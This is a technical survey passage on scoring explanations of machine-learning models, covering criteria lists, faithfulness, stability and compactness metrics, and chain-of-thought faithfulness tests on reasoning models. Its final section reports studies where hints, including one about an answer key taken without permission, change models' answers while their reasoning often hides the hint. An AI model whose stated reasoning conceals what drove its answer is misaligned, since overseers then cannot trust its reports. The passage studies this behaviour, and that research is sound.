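Splitting one property into several can give it too much weight in the combined score. Suppose method A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.4 for brevity, while method B scores 0.5 and 0.7. A has the higher average, 0.65 to 0.60. If the list includes brevity under two names, with the same score for each, B has the higher average, 0.63 to 0.57. In general, if *k* of *n* equally weighted properties measure the same merit, that merit gets *k*/*n* of the total weight.

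Real properties usually overlap only in part. Dembinsky and colleagues concede that consistency and continuity both measure a kind of robustness. They note that an explanation naming the same concept for every input would be as consistent, continuous and parsimonious as possible but almost certainly wrong. It would also be available for every input and take almost no computation. It could therefore get full marks on five of their seven properties and average 0.71 with zero for both fidelity and plausibility. Most of those marks come from one trait, that the explanation ignores the input.

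Two scores can rise together without measuring the same merit, since a well-designed method might be both more faithful and quicker. A better test of whether two properties are distinct is whether anyone could have a reason to want one without the other. Merging properties doesn't remove the problem of double counting either. Of the 41 groups of metrics, 18 measure fidelity directly and only one measures efficiency, so a plain average over metrics would favour fidelity because researchers have devised more tests for it. Numerical weights could correct for this, but only if whoever sets them knows about the overlap.

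### ProtoScore

Researchers can also tailor a list to one kind of explanation. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) adapted the Co-12 to models that classify an input by comparing it with *prototypes*, typical examples learned from the training data. Such a model might classify a heartbeat recording as abnormal because the recording is closest to an abnormal prototype. The model makes this comparison in a *latent space*, where it represents each input as a point. Their benchmark, ProtoScore, gives a model nine scores between 0 and 1 and averages them with equal weights.

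| Criterion | Decision | Measure, or reason for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Scored | How often an input and its prototype get the same output |
| Consistency | Scored | How little the prototypes move after retraining |
| Continuity | Scored | How little an input's prototype changes under small random noise |
| Contrastivity | Scored | Distance between prototypes |
| Covariate complexity | Scored | How clearly each prototype belongs to one cluster of data |
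| Compactness | Scored | Number of prototypes |
| Confidence | Scored | Distance from inputs to their nearest prototypes |
| Completeness | Dropped | Holds by design, since the explanation is the model |
| Composition | Dropped | The same for all the methods compared |
| Controllability | Dropped | Users cannot interact with current prototype models |
| Context | Dropped | Requires user studies |
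| Coherence | Dropped | Requires user studies |
| Input completeness | Added | Share of data clusters with a prototype near the centre |
| Cohesion of latent space | Added | How clearly the data form separate clusters |

Dropping composition cannot affect the ranking, because every method would get the same score on it, but dropping context and coherence can, because methods may well differ in how far their prototypes suit users' needs and expectations. Monke and colleagues accept this limit and intend ProtoScore to help researchers select explanations for user studies, not to replace the studies.

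Monke and colleagues measure correctness by agreement between outputs, which Nauta and colleagues distinguish from correctness. Monke and colleagues have a better defence than most for doing this, because their models do classify by comparison with prototypes. Cohesion of latent space is an odder property to score, since it describes how the model arranges its data and would be the same whichever prototypes the model used.

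It also overlaps with covariate complexity, because both use the *silhouette score*,

*s* = (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is a point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. For covariate complexity the points are prototypes, and for cohesion they are the centres of the clusters. Pulling the clusters apart will tend to raise both scores. Monke and colleagues tested ten models on heartbeat recordings, and across these the two scores have a correlation of about 0.7, so they overlap substantially without being duplicates.

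Two methods, MAP and MSP, produced the ten models, five each. Averaging the published scores over each method's five models shows how much the list matters.

| Criteria included | MAP | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| The seven from the Co-12 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Input completeness alone | 0.66 | 0.04 |

MAP's lead comes entirely from the two added criteria, almost all of it from input completeness. MSP's prototypes usually lie too far from the centres of the clusters to count as representative, which may be a serious defect because a prototype should be typical. But someone who saw only the totals would not know that the methods tie on the original seven properties, or that three of the MSP models have perfect scores for correctness. Monke and colleagues warn that a total can hide weaknesses in individual properties, and advise users to read the separate scores with their own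 purpose in mind.

### Which properties people want for which use

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how important twelve criteria were for different purposes. The criteria include several of the Co-12 and others such as actionability (whether an explanation helps people decide what to do next) and translucence (whether it makes its limitations clear). The participants were 35 experts on explainable AI, most of them researchers, and 32 crowd workers chosen for their experience with investments.

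Each expert considered one of five applications, such as loan assessment or medical diagnosis, and rated the criteria for up to six uses of explanations. The crowd workers considered only an investment tool and first had to pass a training exercise on the criteria. They skipped the question about improving the model because few of them had built one. These are some of the experts' average ratings for four of the uses.

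| Criterion | Improving the model | Judging what the system can do | Making a decision | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.09 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.23 | 3.11 | 4.37 |
| Interactivity | 3.33 | 3.80 | 4.29 | 3.89 |
| Actionability | 3.48 | 3.69 | 3.91 | 3.06 |
| Compactness | 3.42 | 4.00 | 3.31 | 3.03 |
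| Coherence (plausibility) | 3.18 | 3.54 | 3.17 | 2.97 |

Completeness changes rank the most between uses, from third of the twelve criteria for auditing to last for making a decision. One expert explained that completeness matters for understanding the whole system, which is rarely the aim when someone has a single decision to make. Liao and colleagues found that the experts' priorities varied significantly with the use but not with the application. But with only about seven experts per application, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between applications such as hiring and medicine.

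The crowd workers' priorities were broadly similar to the experts'. Both groups rated faithfulness highest overall, followed by translucence and the communication of uncertainty, neither of which is among Dembinsky and colleagues' seven properties. Both rated plausibility near the bottom, although it was a common choice among the papers in Nauta and colleagues' survey that measured just one property. There were some exceptions to this agreement. For judging what a system can do, the crowd workers gave personalization, meaning explanations tailored to the user, 4.28, while the experts gave it 3.63.

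These ratings are opinions. Participants could give every criterion a 5 and never had to accept a longer explanation to get a more faithful one. People who call compactness unimportant may still make more mistakes when given a long explanation. Liao and colleagues caution against relying on the exact numbers and call for experiments. Until those are done, the ratings are more useful for deciding which properties to include than for deciding how much each should count.

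### A bug and a refusal

Suppose a bank's loan classifier has learned to refuse applications from one branch for no good reason, and a developer suspects that something is wrong. She needs faithful and stable explanations for thousands of applications, so she should score the explanation method over many inputs. Length matters less to her. The experts' ratings for improving a model match these priorities, with faithfulness and stability at the top and compactness eighth. Rewarding plausibility would favor explanations that hide the fault, as it would have with the wolf classifier that relied on snow.

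The same classifier refused Alice's application. She has only one explanation, and a good average score for the method doesn't guarantee that hers is right. Her list of properties should include faithfulness, compactness, ease of understanding and actionability. She doesn't need an account of how the classifier treats everyone else unless she suspects discrimination. Liao and colleagues left contesting a decision out of their study, so we can't tell from their ratings whether applicants would agree with this list. The list should leave out plausibility, even though the explanation is for a member of the public. If the branch was the real reason, Alice needs to know that, however strange it sounds, and scoring plausibility would reward the bank for giving her a more ordinary reason instead.

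## Turning a property into a number

Most metrics of faithfulness alter the input, run the model again and compare the result with what the explanation implied. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) breaks such metrics into three choices: which altered inputs to try, which responses from the model count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the responses into one number. Each choice affects the score, which is easiest to see in a model small enough to work through by hand.

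### A four-feature model

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

*s*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.4*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂ + 0.2*x*₃*x*₄,

where a higher score favours approval. Each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no: the applicant has repaid earlier loans (*x*₁), has a steady job (*x*₂), owns a home (*x*₃) and has insured that home (*x*₄). The last term multiplies two features, so a home adds 0.2 only if the applicant has insured it.

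An applicant with all four features, *x* = (1, 1, 1, 1), scores 0.9. A test "removes" a feature by replacing its value with its value in a baseline input *b*. Here the baseline is (0, 0, 0, 0), which scores 0.1, so the four features together account for 0.8 of her score. Three attributions *φ* = (*φ*₁, *φ*₂, *φ*₃, *φ*₄) divide the credit differently.

| Attribution | Values | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
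| Shapley | (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | Add the features to the baseline in every possible order, and average the rise that each one brings |
| Leave-one-out | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | Remove each feature alone and record the drop |
| One reason | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | Keep the largest contribution and discard the rest |

The Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, are 0.1 each for the home and its insurance. Whichever of the two is added second contributes the full 0.2, and each is added second in half of the orders.

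### Predicted and observed changes

An attribution can be read as a set of predictions about how far the score will fall when features change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the error in these predictions and call it *infidelity*:

INFD(*φ*) = E[(*φ*·*I* − (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)))²].

Here *I* lists the amount by which the test lowers each feature, *φ*·*I* = Σ *φᵢIᵢ* is the drop the attribution predicts, and *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*) is the actual drop. E is the average over all the perturbations the evaluator has chosen to try. A lower value is better, and 0 means that every prediction was exact. In the bank example, *I* has a 1 for each removed feature and a 0 for the others, so the predicted drop is the sum of the removed features' attributions.

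Suppose the evaluator removes one feature at a time, and the score falls by 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The Shapley values are wrong by 0.1 for the home and for the insurance, so their infidelity is (0 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.005. Leave-one-out gets 0 because this test repeats the calculation that produced its attribution.

Another option is to remove everything at once and compare the total drop with the sum of the attributions:

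gap = |Σ *φᵢ* − (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*b*))|.

A lower gap is again better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists a gap of zero among the axioms for attribution methods, under the name *completeness*. This requirement is narrower than completeness in the Co-12 because it concerns only the sum. The attribution (0, 0, 0.4, 0.4) also has a gap of zero, although it gives no credit to the applicant's job or her repaid loans. Leave-one-out fails the test because it counts the bonus for an insured home twice.

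| Attribution | Infidelity, single removals | Infidelity, all 15 possible removals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.011 | 0.2 |
| One reason | 0.03 | 0.085 | 0.4 |

Leave-one-out is the most faithful of the three by the first column, but Shapley values are the most faithful by the second, which covers every set of one to four features. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that leave-one-out is optimal when features are removed one at a time, and that Shapley values are optimal when the sets to remove are chosen at random with a certain weighting. "Infidelity" is therefore a family of metrics, and a reported value means little without the perturbations used to compute it.

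The choice can matter to an applicant. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a person whose short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise her risk score by 4, though neither would raise it alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a refusal notice with room for two reasons would omit both. Yet correcting either one would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the bank had recorded her credit use wrongly, she would have no reason to check it.

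Some researchers use a correlation instead of a squared error. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) describes this version as removing many sets of features and checking whether the drops in the model's output correlate with the summed attributions of the removed features. A higher correlation is better. Correlation ignores overall size, so doubling every attribution leaves the result unchanged, whereas infidelity would penalise it.

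### Keeping or deleting a rationale

A rationale has no numbers to compare with the drops, so its metrics ask what happens when the test keeps or deletes the selected features. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify text, define two such metrics for a rationale *R*:

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(only *R* kept),

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* removed).

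In the benchmark, *s* is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. A lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name, because a good rationale should support the answer by itself, while a higher comprehensiveness score is better because removing a good rationale should lower *s*. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the rationale raised *s*.

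| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}: repaid loans, steady job | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| {1, 3}: repaid loans, home | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4}: everything | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

The first two rationales have the same comprehensiveness, because removing either the home or the job lowers the applicant's score by 0.2. They differ in sufficiency because a home without insurance adds nothing to the score.

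The last row shows a weakness of both metrics. A "rationale" that selects the whole input does best on each, although it doesn't narrow the input at all. DeYoung and colleagues therefore control the length. To score an attribution, they take its top *k* words, where *k* is the average length of the rationales that people marked in that dataset, or they average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly warns that tests that perturb words in proportion to their attributions may remove different amounts of information for different methods, and it proposes correcting the scores for the expected loss.

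### Deletion curves

A deletion curve avoids choosing one length. The test removes the features one after another, starting with those the attribution ranks highest, and records the model's output each time. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define the *area over the perturbation curve* as the average drop:

AOPC = (1/*N*) Σ (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with the first *i* features removed)), for *i* = 1 to *N*,

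where *N* is the number of features. Higher is better, because a good ranking makes the output collapse early. The Shapley values put repaid loans first and the job second. Removing features in that order lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The drops are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, so the AOPC is 0.65.

Other papers report the area *under* the deletion curve, where lower is better. An *insertion curve* adds features back to the baseline in the same order, and a larger area under it is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, where higher is better.

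All these curves use only the order of the features. Leave-one-out and the one-reason attribution each give three features the same value, so each method scores 0.65 or 0.60, depending on whether the software happens to remove the job before it has removed both the home and the insurance. A deletion curve may therefore rate the one-reason attribution as highly as the Shapley values, even though the one-reason attribution leaves half of the 0.8 unexplained.

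### Stability and compactness

To measure stability, Yeh and colleagues define *max-sensitivity* as

max ‖*φ*(*y*) − *φ*(*x*)‖, over all inputs *y* with ‖*y* − *x*‖ ≤ *r*,

where *φ*(*x*) is the attribution for input *x*, the bars denote distance, and *r* sets how near a neighbour must be. Lower is better. In practice, a program draws a sample of neighbours and keeps the largest change it finds.

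Suppose *x*₁ is the share of earlier loans that the applicant has repaid, and it falls from 1 to 0.95. Her score falls only from 0.9 to 0.88, and the first number in each of the three attributions falls from 0.4 to 0.38, a distance of 0.02. The attributions should change, because her repayments now contribute less, but max-sensitivity counts the change as instability. A constant explanation would get a perfect sensitivity score, so Yeh and colleagues recommend lowering sensitivity only moderately, by averaging the explanations of neighbouring inputs. They report that this usually reduced infidelity as well.

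A raw distance of 0.02 is hard to interpret, since it may be a large share of one attribution and a small share of another. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, express the change as a fraction of the explanation's own size:

CIES = max(0, 1 − *D*/*W*), with *W* = Σ *wᵢ*|*φᵢ*(*x*)|.

*D* is the average of Σ *wᵢ*|*φᵢ*(*x*) − *φᵢ*(*x*′)| over a sample of slightly altered inputs *x*′. The weight *wᵢ* is proportional to 1 divided by the feature's rank, so a change in the main reason for a decision counts for more than a change in a lower-ranked one. With four features, the weights are 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. A higher CIES is better, with 1 meaning no change and 0 meaning a change at least as large as the explanation itself.

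Compactness has a simpler metric, the number of features with a non-zero attribution. However, a feature with a contribution of 0.0001 counts as much as one with 0.4. *Entropy* takes the sizes into account:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, with *pᵢ* = |*φᵢ*| / Σ |*φⱼ*|,

where *pᵢ* is feature *i*'s share of the total, and features with no share add nothing. The unit is the bit. Lower is more compact: *H* is 0 when one feature has all the credit and 2 when four features share it equally.

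| Attribution | CIES after the change in *x*₁ (higher is better) | Features (lower is better) | Entropy in bits (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.96 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.97 | 4 | 1.92 |
| One reason | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |

The one-reason attribution has the lowest CIES because the same 0.02 is a larger fraction of its smaller total. It reaches an entropy of 0, which looks excellent, only by leaving out half of the applicant's score. Low entropy is a strength when the explanation is also faithful, but sometimes it just reflects a model that uses few features.

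### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An explanation with a comprehensiveness of 0.8 is not necessarily twice as faithful as one with 0.4. Which comparisons are meaningful depends on the type of scale, a distinction that the psychologist S. S. Stevens drew in 1946. On an *ordinal* scale, only the order is meaningful, as with places in a race. On an *interval* scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. Twenty degrees Celsius isn't twice as warm as ten, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. On a *ratio* scale, such as length, zero means none of the quantity, so "twice as much" makes sense.

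The same number can be on a ratio scale for one quantity but not for another. Four features are four times as many as one, but perhaps not four times as hard to understand. A drop of 0.8 in the model's score is twice as large as a drop of 0.4, but the explanation with the larger drop is twice as faithful only if zero drop means no faithfulness and every further 0.1 adds the same amount of it. The first condition usually fails because deleting features at random also lowers the score. If random deletion lowers it by 0.3, the two explanations are 0.5 and 0.1 better than chance, a ratio of five instead of two.

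Infidelity has a similar problem. In the single-removal test, the one-reason attribution scores 0.03, six times the Shapley values' 0.005. But infidelity is a squared error, and the square roots are 0.17 and 0.07, a ratio of about 2.4. Both versions rank the attributions in the same order, and the idea of faithfulness gives no reason to prefer the squared error or its root.

Shanklin and colleagues treat two versions of a metric as equivalent when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This preserves the order of explanations and the relative sizes of the differences between their scores, but not the ratios of the scores. They also allow the multiple and the constant to vary with the model and the input, so a difference of 0.1 may not mean the same thing for two applicants.

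Often only the order of the scores matters. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, built a system that withholds a model's output when the explanation is poor. To create training examples, they labelled the least faithful 10% and the least stable 10% of explanations as low quality. Any rescaling that kept the order would have produced the same labels. The drawback is that a fixed share fails even if every explanation is excellent. Averaging scores requires more than their order, because it assumes that a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 makes up for a fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

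### Anchoring a score

A score is easier to interpret next to the score of a random explanation. DeYoung and colleagues compute the random score by giving words random importance and averaging ten runs. Here is the sufficiency of two explanation methods on four of their datasets, averaged over the five lengths.

| Dataset | Attention | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
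| Fact checking (FEVER) | 0.122 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | 0.217 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| Inference between sentences (e-SNLI) | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

Lower scores are better, but a lower score doesn't always mean a larger improvement over random words. LIME scored 0.389 on sentence inference and beat random words by 0.098. Attention scored 0.217 on commonsense questions but beat random words by only 0.007, and on sentence inference it did worse than random words.

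If a correct explanation is also known, its score can fix the other end of the scale. With *q* for an explanation's score, *q*₀ for the random score and *q*₁ for the correct one, the anchored score is

*A* = (*q* − *q*₀)/(*q*₁ − *q*₀).

The anchored score is 0 at chance level and 1 for the correct explanation, whether higher or lower raw values were better. In the bank's model, a random pair of features has an average sufficiency of 0.47. According to the model's formula, repaid loans and the job support the model's score better than any other pair, with a sufficiency of 0.2. The rationale {1, 3}, at 0.4, then gets an anchored score of 0.25. If the zero point were the *worst* pair, at 0.6, it would get 0.5, so the report should give the anchors along with the score. The anchors also fix only two points on the scale. Equal steps between them must still be shown to represent equal differences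 in the property, just as someone who marks the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer must still show that the liquid expands evenly in between.

Edin and colleagues show that comparing models requires anchors. They take two models that add up weighted features, one with weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and the other with (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2). When all the features are 1, the weights are the correct attributions. These attributions get an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second model depends mostly on one feature and its output falls faster as features are removed. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compare AOPC across models, and they suspect that some of the conclusions are wrong.

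For neural networks, nobody can read off the correct attribution, so they search for the orders of removal with the highest and lowest AOPC and use these as anchors:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest)/(highest − lowest).

On the same dataset, the highest possible AOPC averaged 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be near the top for the first and poor for the second. Normalising changed the ranking of models in the paper's experiments. An exact search must try every order of removal, about 479 million for twelve features, so the paper also gives an approximation that extends only the most promising partial orders. The top anchor here is the best attainable score, which may not belong to a correct explanation, because an order of removal could also reach it if the network reacts oddly to damaged inputs.

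### Choosing a baseline input

Sarpong and Commey list several common baselines: all zeros, the average input, a random training example, or a replacement suited to the data, such as a blurred copy of an image. None of these baselines is neutral. For example, removing a black pixel changes nothing when the baseline is a black image, so the test cannot detect that a dark region mattered.

A different baseline can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the bank compares its applicant with someone who has only a steady job, (0, 1, 0, 0).

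| Baseline | Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | {1, 2}: repaid loans, job | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | {1, 3}: repaid loans, home | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | {1, 2}: repaid loans, job | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | {1, 3}: repaid loans, home | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With the first baseline, {1, 2} does better than {1, 3} on sufficiency, and the two tie on comprehensiveness. With the second, they tie on sufficiency, and {1, 3} does better on comprehensiveness. Neither result is a mistake, because the job helps to explain why she scores higher than a person who has nothing, but not why she scores higher than another person with a job.

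The purpose of an explanation may help to determine which comparison is relevant. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The official guidance gives two example methods for choosing these reasons, which compare the applicant either with the average of those at or slightly above the passing score or with the average of all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo, who illustrated it with a much more favourable reference, the 75th percentile of each feature. They argue for a reference close to the passing score, because the notice should help an applicant see where she fell short. Many different profiles lie close to that score, so this argument narrows the choice of reference but does not settle it.

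### Inputs that could not occur

Removing *x*₃ alone creates an applicant who has insured her home but doesn't own one. No such person exists, but the metrics depend on how the model would score her. Compare the bank's model with

*s*′(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.4*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂ + 0.2*x*₄,

which ignores *x*₃. The two models agree on every possible applicant, since anyone with *x*₄ = 1 must also have *x*₃ = 1. Yet leave-one-out gives the home 0.2 in the first model and 0 in the second.

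For a known formula, the result from the impossible applicant is useful because it correctly shows that the first model uses *x*₃. A neural network, however, wasn't trained on photographs with grey squares cut out, so it hasn't necessarily learned a sensible response to them. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites researchers who point out that when the output falls for such a photograph, it is hard to tell whether the network has lost information or is just reacting to a strange input.

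One remedy is to use replacements that appeared in the model's training. Some language models are trained on text in which a mask token hides certain words, and Edin and colleagues use that token to remove words. GPT-2 has no mask token, so they use its end-of-text token instead. For images, Yeh and colleagues remove whole squares instead of scattered pixels, but for a different reason. The pixels around a single missing pixel reveal most of what it showed.

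Another remedy is to draw the replacement values from real cases that match the features left in place. This keeps the inputs realistic, but Sarpong and Commey note that it requires estimating how all the features depend on one another. It also hides the difference between the bank's two models. Every applicant with home insurance owns a home, so "removing" the home from our applicant would always put it back, and leave-one-out would score home ownership 0 in both models.

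In a third approach, ROAR, Sara Hooker and colleagues delete the supposedly important features from the data and train a new model for each fraction deleted, so that the model is familiar with the gaps. This takes a lot of computation, and the results describe the new models rather than the original. If the bank trained a model without the home column, that model could rely on insurance instead, and the small loss of accuracy would wrongly suggest that the original model did not use the home column. DeYoung and colleagues keep the original model and accept the unfamiliar inputs.

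Evaluators can also compare two curves that have the same problem, so that damage affecting both equally cancels out. *Back to the Baseline* mentions one such metric, SRG (symmetric relevance gain), which compares removing the most important features first with removing the least important first. Subtracting deletion from insertion works in much the same way, but *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* still repeats its tests with a second type of perturbation because the scores depend on the type used.

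Insertion and deletion scores can mislead even when the altered images look realistic. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that these scores measure only the output, so the network might reach the right answer from a partly restored image through a different computation. Heatmaps optimised for the insertion score can score well without preserving the internal features behind the original answer.

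### What an average can hide

Most of these metrics end with an average, and the type of average can decide the result. Over the 15 possible removals in the bank's model, leave-one-out makes 4 wrong predictions, each off by 0.2. The Shapley values make 8, each off by 0.1. Leave-one-out is exactly right more often, the average size of the error is the same for both, and the average *squared* error is lower for the Shapley values. Infidelity uses the squared error, which penalises a few large mistakes more than many small ones.

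The problem recurs when researchers average scores across people. A method with an infidelity of 0.01 for each of 100 applicants has the same mean as one with an infidelity of 0 for 95 of them and 0.2 for the other five. Those five may get seriously misleading explanations. Positive and negative results can also cancel out, so an average comprehensiveness near zero might mean that the rationales never mattered or that deleting them had large effects in both directions. Some metrics avoid this by averaging the absolute change.

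Max-sensitivity keeps only the worst case, so a single odd neighbour can determine the score. The score also tends to rise as the program tries more neighbours. A more informative report would give the mean together with the score that the worst 5% or 10% of explanations fail to reach. It would also break the scores down by group, because the five applicants with bad explanations may have something in common, such as the branch where they applied.

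## Scoring explanations of language models

A language model can explain its answers in sentences, which contain no attribution scores to check against changes in its output. Many language models also write a *chain of thought*, a series of steps leading up to the answer, and developers train *reasoning models* to write long ones. Researchers usually test the faithfulness of such text by changing the input in a way that changes the answer, then checking whether the text mentions what they changed.

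### Hints that change the answer

The most common version of this test uses hints. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the answer switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should acknowledge it. Each switch gets a yes or a no, and the score is a rate:

rate = (switches where the explanation acknowledges the hint) / (all switches).

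If 30 out of 100 answers switch when a hint is added, and 12 of the 30 explanations acknowledge the hint, the acknowledgement rate is 40%. The other 70 answers do not count. Some of the 30 switches may be accidental, because almost any change to a prompt can alter an answer. If 5 are accidental, their explanations should leave the hint out, so perfectly faithful explanations would score only 25 out of 30, or 83%.

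Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hints to questions from MMLU, which has exam questions on many subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

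In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each of 498 questions came with hints towards the same wrong option. Five kinds of hint given in words led the models to switch their answers 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint to reach its answer. It judged that 69.7% did, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the rate also varied with the kind of hint.

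| Hint | Switches | Rate of acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate depends partly on which hints cause the most switches. If each kind of hint had equal weight, the rate would be 63.3% instead of 69.7%, because the hints that caused the most switches were also acknowledged most often in the chains of thought. Two models could both have the rates in the table for each hint and still have different overall rates. If 90 of the first model's 100 switches came from the professor hint and 10 from the stolen key hint, its overall rate would be 56%. If the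 second model's numbers were the reverse, its overall rate would be 77%. A fair comparison of models therefore needs separate rates for each hint.

### Five rates for one model

Researchers have often run these tests on DeepSeek-R1, and its rate has varied widely. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) reported a rate of 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 1,193 switches by DeepSeek-R1 in three ways.

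| Source | Who or what identified acknowledgements | Rate for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A language model | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | A language model | 59% |
| Young | Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% |
| Young | A search for set phrases | 91.6% |
| Young | The same search, then three language models for the remaining cases | 94.8% |

The rates from different studies are hard to compare because the hints differed, and the version of the model may have too. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, which may have made them easier to acknowledge. But the last three rows differ only in how Young identified acknowledgements. A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, even if the chain of thought sets the professor's view aside and then argues for the same option on other grounds. Sonnet applied a stricter test, judging whether the reasoning depended on the hint.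 Across all 12 models, 883 of the 2,034 switches caused by the professor were counted as acknowledged by the search and panel but not by Sonnet, while 2 were counted only by Sonnet.

The score also depends on which text the tester reads. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers that followed them. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. A user who sees only the final answer gets a much less complete explanation than the chain-of-thought rate suggests.

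### Unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A chain of thought may leave out the hint yet describe its other steps correctly. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains failed to acknowledge the hint. They then ran two other tests on these chains. One replaces the whole chain with three dots, and the other trains the model to unlearn individual reasoning steps. Both count a chain as faithful if the model's answer changes. More than 20% of the chains passed the first test in many settings, and 60% did in one. For one model, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that the second test could evaluate passed it in every setting.

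These results show that the chains influenced the answers, but not that they described the reasoning correctly. For example, a chain could support the hinted option with invented facts, and deleting it would still change the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the chain of thought. Let *x* be the question and *x*ₕ the question with a hint, let *c* and *c*ₕ be the chains the model writes for them, and let *p* be the probability it gives to the hinted option. Then

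direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*),

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*),

each averaged over many questions. Suppose the hinted option has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old chain raises it to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25. Removing the hint but inserting the chain written under its influence raises it to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero in all their tests of the three small models, although the chains did not mention the hint.

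Zaman and Srivastava infer that such chains are more than rationalisations of an answer the model had already reached. That seems right, but a reader sees only an argument for the hinted option, with no sign of what produced it. The argument may be a fair account of the steps to the answer and still be useless for discovering undue influence. Calling the argument incomplete doesn't make the omission less serious for someone looking for that influence.

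### What a rate can hide

A rate of 40% may mean that four in ten questions always get an explanation that acknowledges the hint, while the other six never do. It may also mean that every question gets one in four runs out of ten. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so repeated runs can distinguish these cases. For this purpose, Zaman and Srivastava use a score they call *faithful@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs acknowledges the hint:

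faithful@*k* = average over questions of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*).

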